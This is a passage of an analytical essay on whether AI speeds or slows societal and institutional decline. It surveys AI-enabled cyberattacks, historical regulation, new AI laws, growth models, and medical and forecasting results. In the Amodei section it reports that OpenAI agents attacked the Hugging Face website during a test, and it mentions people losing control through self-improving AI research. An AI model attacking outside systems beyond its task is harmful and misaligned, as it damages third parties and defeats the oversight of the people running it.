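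According to the British centre, ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen, and the current tools make so much noise on a network that they are easy to detect. Future tools may be quieter. David Chismon, one of the centre's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* explains that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a target's computer, but a hospital might have to cancel operations if its own agent shut down the wrong machine. The autumn attacks therefore support premise 4 over a period of months, but they do not yet show that defenders will stay behind.

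### Gabe and Shimi on technological shocks

In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, the bloggers Gabe and Shimi (2026) offer a general explanation for episodes like this. Any new technology has both harmful and useful applications, and they think people find the harmful ones first. Society suffers a shock, which laws, customs and treaties gradually absorb, and in the end the technology rarely does more harm than good. But in recent decades, they argue, technology has developed faster while institutions have become weaker and more rigid, so societies no longer absorb these shocks reliably. They go further than the pessimistic case and expect human extinction if AI development continues as it has.

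Their main example is nuclear technology. Governments built nuclear bombs about a decade before they supplied civilians with nuclear electricity, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Nuclear power now causes fewer deaths per unit of electricity than most other sources.

Gabe and Shimi argue that harmful applications are easier to find because destroying things takes less energy than building them. Smashing a glass is easier than making one, but which applications people discover also depends on what they are looking for, and useful products usually make more money. Suppose one person takes 100 days to find a useful application and only 10 days to find a harmful one. If 10,000 people are looking for useful applications and 100 for harmful ones, they will find 100 useful applications a day and 10 harmful ones. One harmful application could still do more damage than all the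 useful ones repair, but that is a separate argument from how easy harmful applications are to find.

Nuclear history does not fit the premise well either. Enrico Fermi's team ran a controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, more than two and a half years before the first bomb test. Bombs came before power stations largely because governments were at war and paid for bombs. Doctors were using X-rays to find broken bones within weeks of Wilhelm Röntgen's announcement in 1895, and only later learned about the burns and cancers they caused.

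Many harms are side effects that nobody was looking for. IEP Bocconi's *Is Technology Our Enemy?* borrows the historian Edward Tenner's term "bite-back" for these unexpected results of an innovation. Such harms can last longer than deliberate ones because people first have to discover them. If harmful uses were the easiest to find, societies would at least know early what to correct.

Computer security is closer to what Gabe and Shimi describe. If a company's software has 1,000 faults and the company repairs 99% of them, an attacker still has 10 to choose from and needs only one. But the company can find these faults with the same searches an attacker uses.

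Burja (2020), in *How Social Engineering Drives Technology*, questions the idea of a shock. He argues that a society must deliberately reorganise itself to adopt a technology, which requires working institutions. If he is right, weak institutions would slow both a technology's spread and the response to it. This is plausible for railways, or for AI in hospitals, which need trained staff and new rules. It does not apply to a program like ARTEX, which a criminal can download without any such reorganisation.

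### A model of a growing backlog

A simple model shows how a society that is coping could stop coping after a small change. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Ten serious problems reach a government each year. With no unfinished work it could solve 12 a year, but each unsolved problem ties up staff and money and lowers that number by 0.1. If B is the backlog of unsolved problems, the government solves 12 − 0.1B a year, and the backlog changes each year by

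10 − (12 − 0.1B) = 0.1B − 2

This is zero when the backlog is 20. A backlog of 15 shrinks by half a problem in the first year, then faster, and is gone in about 15 years. A backlog of 25 grows by half a problem in the first year and passes 40 in the same time.

AI could change both the number of new problems and the number that the government solves:

| Change | Backlog above which the government loses ground | What happens to a backlog of 15 |
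|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Shrinks |
| One more problem a year | 10 | Grows |
| Two more solved a year | 40 | Shrinks faster |
| Both | 30 | Shrinks faster |

One extra problem a year is an increase of only 10%, but it halves the backlog that the government can handle. A single bad year can also do lasting damage. If a war adds 10 problems to a backlog of 15, the backlog will keep growing after the war ends.

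Evidence that AI creates problems is therefore not enough to establish premise 4. If AI adds one problem a year but also helps solve one more each year, the threshold stays at 20. Even if the threshold fell to 10, a government with a backlog of 5 would be safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* makes a similar point about the gap between what AI can do and people's ability to control it. The gap can widen without disaster if safeguards have a margin to spare, but it may also be dangerous already, even if it stays the same.

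Software maintenance may be heading for a backlog of this kind. The Record reports that AI is quickly uncovering faults that had stayed hidden for years, and that Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" of urgent updates. Technicians who spend all their time installing updates cannot replace the old systems that keep producing faults.

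In the model, unsolved problems always make a government less effective. But sometimes a crisis frightens people into acting. If the government instead solved 8 + 0.1B problems a year, the backlog would settle at 20 wherever it started. Premise 4 depends heavily on which assumption is closer to the truth, and there are historical examples of both.

### How long earlier corrections took

Leaded petrol, nuclear weapons and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer all did serious harm or threatened to, and governments eventually limited all three. The delays were very different:

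| | Clear warning | First major binding limit | Delay | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol in the United States | 1924 | 1973 | 49 years | Carmakers came to need unleaded fuel |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1963 | 18 years | A near-war, and tests that rivals could detect |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | 1974 | 1987 | 13 years | Visible damage, few producers and new substitutes |

American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923 because it stopped engines from knocking. The following year, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. The companies suspended sales while a government committee investigated, then resumed them in 1926 after the committee found no good grounds for a ban. For about the next four decades, the industry paid for most of the research on whether leaded petrol was safe. Small doses did their damage slowly, mostly to children's brains,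 so parents could not see the cause.

In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that people carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural. The American government ordered cuts to the lead in petrol in 1973. To meet limits on other pollutants, carmakers fitted most new cars from 1975 with catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so those cars needed unleaded petrol regardless of the order. Americans' average blood lead level fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, 97 years after the deaths in New Jersey.

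The response to ozone damage was much faster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, came to support limits as it developed substitutes to sell. Even so, scientists do not expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

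Fear of a nuclear disaster did more to bring about limits on nuclear weapons than their invention did. An American plan for international control failed in 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. In October 1962 the two countries came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Less than a year later they and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where others could detect a violation. Most other countries later promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, under a treaty opened for signature in 1968. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000.

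Gabe and Shimi count this as a shock that institutions absorbed, but luck also helped, as when Stanislav Petrov judged a computer warning of an American missile attack to be false in 1983. The correction may not last, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

In two of these cases a crisis made governments more effective, contrary to the assumption in the backlog model. The Cuban crisis and the ozone hole each led to a treaty within about two years. The deaths in New Jersey also caused alarm, but companies that profited from lead controlled most of the later evidence. Three cases are too few to give a reliable average. All three are also problems that governments eventually tackled, and including climate change would make the record look worse.

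AI shares some of the features that made ozone depletion easier to correct. A handful of companies build the most advanced models, and many people can see some of the harms. But those companies have no equally profitable substitute to sell, and they have borrowed heavily to build data centres, whose revenue they need to repay the debt. In a race like the one modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, a more careful developer also risks losing to a less careful one. And governments would find it harder to detect a rival training a dangerous model than to detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere.

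### Laws, agreements and voters

Lawmakers have nevertheless started sooner with AI than they did in any of the three earlier cases. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, just over three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) explains that the Californian law makes large developers publish safety plans, protects employees who report dangers and requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), though the audits start only in 2028.

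These laws address a problem that delayed action on lead, which was that companies controlled the evidence of harm. An official who learns of a dangerous failure within three days can act before it spreads. But the laws mostly require companies to disclose information, and do little to limit which models they may release. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company the law covers.

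The state laws would probably have prevented few of the autumn's cyberattacks. They apply to large developers, whereas many attackers used free tools and cheap open models that anyone can copy. ARTEX also spread faster than officials could respond. People were misusing it by August, but the FBI did not issue an alert until 13 November. Three years is fast for a legislature, but several generations of AI models came out in that time.

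The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The deadlines are short, and auditors could find problems that companies have missed or hidden, but a company that breaks a voluntary promise risks little more than its reputation.

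Most Americans seem to want more than this. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a poll in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. By contrast, most drivers in the early years of leaded petrol had no idea that it might harm them. However, people do not always vote on their worries, and those who agree that AI is moving too fast may disagree about what to do.

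The midterm elections of November 2026 gave that opinion some political force. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) concludes that AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly, and groups that favour safety rules did well. Strong federal legislation is now much more likely, though it would need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

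Within four years of ChatGPT's release, American voters noticed a problem and candidates adjusted to it. This counts against the strongest version of premise 4, in which AI's harms leave voters too confused or powerless to respond. The 2026 election has not yet corrected anything, because the new Congress does not meet until January 2027.

Europe began earlier and has since slowed down. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, with strict duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help choose job applicants. Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment postponed them to December 2027, and others to August 2028. The European Commission had argued that companies could not comply properly because the technical standards were late. That may be a good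 reason, but the delay leaves job applicants without the protection for another 16 months.

The same amendment banned apps that use AI to make fake nude images of real people, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. Legislators could agree on it quickly because the harm is obvious, the victims are identifiable and few respectable companies depend on the product. High-risk systems are harder to regulate because hospitals, banks and employers already use them and because an unfair rejection is difficult to prove. Societies are therefore likely to be slowest to correct the kind of harm that the pessimistic case emphasises, which ordinary organisations cause through their normal work.

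International agreement is further behind. On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the world's advanced AI, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. The Montreal Protocol also started modestly, with a plan to halve the use of the main CFCs, and governments agreed to phase them out completely three years later. But the United States, then the largest producer of CFCs, had signed it from the start.

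## The case that AI slows or reverses decline

Slow correction matters less if a technology does much more good than harm. Premise 5 of the pessimistic case is that AI's benefits do not make up for its damage, and few pessimists have tried to count both. Their opponents argue that technology has greatly improved life over the long run and that societies would stagnate without AI. They add that AI already helps some struggling services and spreads slowly enough for people to adapt.

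### Two centuries of longer, richer lives

Estimates for the early nineteenth century are rough, because few countries kept good records, but the change since then is far too large to be a mistake:

| | Early nineteenth century | Recently |
|---|---|---|
| World life expectancy | About 29 years | 73 years |
| Children who die before the age of five | About 43% | Under 4% |
| Yearly income per person, at 2011 prices | About $1,100 | About $15,000 |
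| People too poor to meet basic needs | About three quarters | About a tenth |

People adopted steam power, electricity, cars and computers during these two centuries. Each did serious harm, and a pessimist could often have made a good case at the time. In 1840, after six decades of Engels' pause, someone in Britain had reason to expect, wrongly, that machines would never raise wages much.

Simple versions of this argument give technology too much credit. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston compared income and life expectancy across countries in the 1930s and the 1960s. People in the later period lived longer at every level of income, and he estimated that rising incomes explained only 10–25% of the worldwide gain. Most of it came from things a country could have without first becoming rich, such as vaccines, insecticides and an understanding of germs. In England and Wales, the death rate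 from tuberculosis fell by roughly four fifths before doctors had a drug to cure it.

Some inventions did little good until a government acted. Life expectancy in Glasgow fell from about 35 years in the early 1820s to about 27 around 1840, as industry drew people into a crowded city with too little clean water. The city council later took over the water supply and in 1859 began piping water from a Highland loch. Economists disagree about how much such projects achieved. David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated in 2005 that clean water caused nearly half the fall in deaths in large American cities in the early twentieth century. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees studied more cities and found in 2022 that no public health measure they examined had contributed substantially to the fall.

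Schooling mattered too. Emmanuela Gakidou and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in child deaths between 1970 and 2009 to women's increased education. A study led by the World Health Organization credits vaccines with 40% of the fall in infant deaths since 1974. Adding these shares together would count some prevented deaths twice, because the causes depend on one another. For example, if a village needs both a vaccine and a clinic to prevent measles, and 10 fewer children die once it has them, all 10 prevented deaths could be attributed to either one.

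A pessimist can therefore accept the whole record and still worry, because earlier inventions improved lives when governments were building waterworks and schools, whereas AI has arrived while many governments are becoming less democratic. This argument is more convincing for politics than for child health, where the institutions still work.

The record could also mislead because only survivors can write it. Imagine 1,000 planets, each with a 1% chance every year of destroying itself with nuclear weapons. After 80 years about 450 are left, and historians on each can point to 80 years without such a disaster. Our nuclear history is therefore weak evidence that we were safe. But this problem arises only with disasters that leave no historians, so it doesn't affect child mortality figures, which count the children who died. Since the pessimistic case is mostly about ordinary, accumulating harms,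 the record is good evidence against it.

### Ageing, shrinking populations and slower research

Societies face serious problems even without AI. More than half of countries now have too few births to keep their populations steady without immigration, and the United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s. At South Korea's 2024 birth rate, 100 people would have about 38 children and 14 grandchildren.

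Research is also getting harder. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar trends in farming and medicine. These findings fit Tainter's view that solving problems becomes more expensive.

In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones asked what happens if ideas get harder to find while the number of people who look for them shrinks. In a simple version of his model,

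yearly growth of knowledge = c × N ÷ A^β

where N is the number of researchers, A is the stock of knowledge, c is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Income per person rises in step with A. Suppose that knowledge now grows by 2% a year and that β is 3, close to the estimate by Bloom and colleagues for the American economy. If N shrinks by a fraction n each year, knowledge approaches a ceiling of

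(1 + β × 0.02 ÷ n)^(1/β)

times today's level. With n at 1%, that is the cube root of 7, or about 1.9:

| Number of researchers | Knowledge after 100 years (today = 1) | After 200 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 1% a year | 2.2 | 3.4 | No limit |
| Stays the same | 1.9 | 2.4 | No limit |
| Shrinks by 1% a year | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Jumps tenfold, then shrinks by 1% a year | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

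Jones calls the outcome of a shrinking population the "Empty Planet", in which living standards stop rising while people gradually disappear. AI that does research could prevent this. A single large boost, as in the last row, would only raise the ceiling, but N could keep growing as long as companies added computing power.

The result holds only if birth rates stay low for centuries and research depends on the number of people. It also leaves out the many talented people in poor countries who never get the chance to become researchers. A pessimist can add that a ceiling is not a decline. People with nearly twice today's income could still be well governed, and a slowdown over a century is no reason to hurry with AI.

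Ageing will cause trouble sooner. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units each and together support 30 pensioners, who receive 40 units each. Each worker pays 12 and keeps 88. If the number of pensioners doubles, each worker has to pay 24, and output per worker must rise by 12% for workers to keep 88 again. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, who expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over three years. At that pace, AI alone would take about 24 years to raise output by 12%. Gains of that size would be a real help with pensions, though they are much smaller than AI companies promise.

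AI also may not speed up discovery as much as it speeds up researchers. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, points out that individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He expects AI to worsen this "production-progress paradox", because people who consult the same models will develop similar ideas. The recent proofs in mathematics are evidence against his prediction in fields where a computer can check the answer, but his group's tests so far support it in more open-ended research.

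### Could faster growth make the world safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, an economist who later worked at OpenAI, made a bolder argument for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which he has since revised with Philip Trammell. In his model, the yearly risk of a catastrophe rises with what people consume and falls with what they spend on safety. As people get richer, another car adds less to their lives and staying alive becomes worth more, so they move money into safety. The risk therefore rises at first and then falls, and faster growth gets society through the dangerous years sooner.

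Suppose the world runs a 0.5% risk of catastrophe every year until its income has quadrupled, after which it can afford good protection. With growth of 1% a year, the dangerous period lasts 139 years and the total risk is 50%. With growth of 2% it lasts 70 years and the risk is 30%, and with growth of 4% it lasts 35 years and the risk is 16%. If growth stopped, a catastrophe would eventually be almost certain.

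The argument works only if safety spending is effective. If risk rises much faster with consumption than it falls with safety spending, no amount of safety spending can offset the increase. The argument also assumes that society chooses its spending collectively and sensibly. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, each developer instead cuts safety to get ahead of the others.

It matters even more whether the danger comes from the passage of time or from inventing things. In the example, each passing year adds risk, as it might with a stockpile of nuclear weapons. Suppose instead that quadrupling income takes 70 major inventions, each with a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then 30% at any speed. If haste doubles the risk of each invention, the total rises to about 50%. AI seems to carry both kinds of risk. It could help end older dangers sooner, but most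 of the danger from AI comes from its development and early use, so Aschenbrenner's argument does not justify building it as fast as possible.

### AI in clinics

The most direct reply to the pessimist is that AI can make failing services work, and some of the best evidence comes from medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in which an AI system and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the AI was right 83% of the time, while the doctors, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

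These are large differences, but a correct diagnosis helps only if the patient gets treatment. In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gave some clinicians a tool that checked their decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Of their patients, 3.8% later said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so even a useful tool may have little visible effect on how they feel.

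A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening came closer to measuring health. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two doctors. AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and cut the doctors' reading work by 44%. In the two years after screening, 12% fewer women in the AI group were diagnosed with a cancer that screening had missed. This difference could again be due to chance, but the trial shows that the hospitals saved work without missing more cancers.

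Hartzog and Silbey would point out that doctors who use AI may lose skills. A 2025 study in Poland followed doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during bowel examinations. When they worked without it, they found growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before AI was introduced. The study compared two periods rather than randomised groups, so something other than AI may explain the drop. Patients examined with AI may also still have been better off. But a hospital that relies on AI needs a plan for when the system fails.

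### Hurricane warnings

Weather forecasts are easier to judge because they can soon be checked against the actual weather. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) found that early in the season the model predicted storms' paths up to 30% better than the official American forecasts at five days.

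An extra day of warning could save many lives. If a city takes 60 hours to evacuate, a reliable forecast 48 hours ahead comes too late, but one 72 hours ahead gives officials 12 hours to decide. People must also be able to act on the warning. Official forecasts put New Orleans in the path of Hurricane Katrina more than two days before it struck in 2005, but more than 1,000 people died, partly because the flood defences failed and many residents had no car. In Bangladesh, a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in 1970, while a very strong one in 2007 killed about 3,400, because the country had built shelters and trained volunteers to warn people door to door.

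### AI as a mediator

AI might also help people govern themselves. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who believed good public decisions come from free and reasoned discussion. In their 2024 study, British participants in small groups each wrote their views on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements that the group might share. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used those rankings as votes to choose a winner. Members then criticised the winning draft, and the system wrote a new one.

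Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. After the process, agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points on average. The revised statements gave extra weight to dissenters' criticisms, so the system did more than repeat the majority's view.

These discussions had no practical consequences, however, and the participants had agreed to take part politely. Real interests were at stake in 2015, when Taiwan's government used Polis, a program that groups people by their opinions and looks for points they share, to help settle how Uber could operate there. The government adopted the resulting rules. But software that finds a compromise cannot make a powerful group accept it. Ministers did not have to follow such recommendations, and Taiwan used the process less in later years.

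### AI in government offices

In his optimistic 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei imagines an AI that would "give you everything you're legally entitled to" and help people follow confusing rules. He thinks badly run services are a major cause of cynicism about government. If he is right, better services could also restore some trust.

Results so far are modest. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants an AI assistant from Microsoft, and they reported that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average. If accurate, that would equal the work of nearly 1,200 full-time staff, but people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. One department evaluated the same assistant and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

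A pessimist would also say that AI's effect depends on what the office is trying to do. The assistant that Amodei imagines would have helped a Dutch parent claim childcare benefits correctly, but the tax authority could have used the same technology to find more parents who were €300 short. As the amplification thesis implies, a ministry that wants fewer people to claim is unlikely to buy software that helps them do so.

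### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to change society as much as electricity did, but over decades. They argue that a new AI method has no effect until somebody builds a product with it, and that the product has little effect until organisations change how they work. For example, a model may read scans perfectly in a laboratory, but a company still has to get it approved and connect it to hospital records, and the hospital has to reorganise its staff. Each stage takes time, which lets people notice problems and write rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing part of people's work, and they argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from whatever goes wrong.

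*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls institutions an important source of stability but says they need serious reform to cope with AI. For example, it argues that even if AI discovers drugs quickly, slow clinical trials will delay the benefits, so governments should look for ways to test drugs faster. This view comes close to accepting premise 1 while rejecting the pessimist's conclusion.

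Adoption data from 2026 mostly support the claim of slow change. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that the share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early autumn 2026. At that rate, it would pass 50% around the end of 2029. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports a higher share, 40.7%, among firms with 250 or more staff.

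Surveys that ask different questions give much higher figures. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms use AI, and FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) says that more than half of businesses pay for it, a figure apparently based on one payment company's customers. But the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on jobs or productivity at their firms so far. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports a similar result from the Census Bureau, which found that 95.7% of businesses saw no change in employment from AI.

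Software engineering is a harder test, because AI already writes nearly all the code at many companies. In the note on research, Narayanan says that these companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and that it is unclear whether users are better off. People who hand every well-defined task to AI still have to decide what to build and judge whether it works.

AI has advanced faster than Narayanan expected. According to a comment under *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an online discussion, he said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special preparation in 2025 or 2026. AI agents now come close to this, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk, Narayanan still considered the framework correct unless there was a break with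 the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute depends on whether AI will come to do everything people can, including managing other AI. If it does, organisations will not have to wait for people to reorganise them.

The pessimist has a good reply that doesn't depend on such a break. Many benefits need an organisation to change first, whereas a criminal with ARTEX or a plaintiff with a chatbot can start straight away. Slow adoption gives a hospital time to adapt, but it also delays the benefits, and meanwhile the hospital has to defend itself against attackers who adopted AI at once. The evidence of 2026 favours the pessimist on this point, at least for the next few years.

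### Amodei's hopes and later warnings

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* predicts that AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners could fit 50–100 years of progress in biology into 5–10. He argues that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive most of this progress, and that scientists could often have made them years earlier. For example, scientists knew about the CRISPR system in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes. He therefore thinks a much larger number of capable researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. The results might include cures for most cancers and a doubling of the human lifespan.

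Kapoor and colleagues cite this prediction as an example of ignoring bottlenecks, which is a little unfair. Amodei lists several things that more intelligence cannot quickly overcome, such as the time cells take to grow, missing data and laws on human trials. He argues that trials go much faster when a drug works very well, as with the COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators approved in about nine months. But he presents his numbers as guesses, and he sells the technology. He acknowledges that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about AI's benefits.

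Amodei is less confident about economic growth in poor countries than about medicine, because corruption and weak institutions get in the way. He also sees "no strong reason to believe" that AI will favour democracy and peace as it favours health, and he worries that it will improve propaganda and surveillance. His hope depends on democracies staying ahead in AI and using it well. The pessimist can therefore point out that even a leading optimist does not claim that AI will repair political institutions by itself.

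Amodei has since become more worried. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he called it "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI will give them, though he still thought the odds were good. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei 2026) compared legislators to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He wrote that AI could go from a toy to outperforming the best human experts in the years Congress may need to pass a law. This is premise 4, and it contradicts the claim that people will have time to adapt.

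In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asked AI companies to slow down. Amodei said that progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that OpenAI agents had attacked the website Hugging Face during a test in July. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones, but he now thought researchers could learn a great deal in an extra year or two. Aschenbrenner thinks faster progress improves safety by creating the wealth to pay for it, whereas Amodei thinks that making AI safe takes time.

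*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators with employee-like access, and would limit how fast AI may be used to improve AI. Amodei still opposes a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Narayanan, who disagrees with him about the speed of change, also considers fully automated AI research a good target for regulation, because people could lose control once nobody supervises the process.

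Amodei's company, Anthropic, has itself done little to slow down. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Earlier that month, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year before. If work that once took a year now takes six months, a six-week delay offsets less than a quarter of the time saved. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, so Amodei wants a law that applies to all of them.

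### Whether better lives repair institutions

Amodei expects that if AI cures many diseases and makes people richer, democracy will grow stronger, because people want more say in public life once their other needs are met. Rich countries are more democratic on average. But Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found in 2008 that countries whose incomes grew faster over the twentieth century did not become more democratic than others, after accounting for long-standing differences between countries. Over the last two decades, health has improved while self-government has weakened, which also suggests that individuals can keep benefiting for a long time without politics improving.

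AI alternatives to a bad institution can even let it stay bad. The economist Albert Hirschman noticed in the 1960s that Nigeria's railways ran very badly although lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about service, and were most likely to demand improvements, switched to lorries, and the government covered the railways' financial losses. AI could have the same effect on a bad public clinic. Suppose its patients make 100 complaints a year, and 80 of them come from the 200 patients with the most education. If those 200 start to rely on a paid AI doctor, complaints fall to 20. The clinic's managers may conclude that the service has improved, even though the remaining patients get the same care as before.

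AI also makes complaining easier, as the rise in court cases brought without lawyers shows. If the remaining patients used it to write clear complaints, the managers would hear from them for the first time. The clinic might improve if the managers had to respond, but not if they received so many machine-written complaints that they ignored them all.

Penda's clinics in Nairobi are an encouraging example of an organisation that improved along with its service. At first, clinicians often ignored the tool's most serious warnings. Managers then coached them and tracked how they responded, and the share of visits that ended with such a warning unresolved fell from more than a third to about a fifth. The clinicians also began to trigger fewer serious warnings, which suggests that they were learning from the tool as well as relying on it. Penda's managers wanted to know about mistakes and had the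 authority to correct them, whereas Sandra Palmen's superiors at the Dutch tax authority had an accurate account of their mistakes in 2017 and did not act on it.
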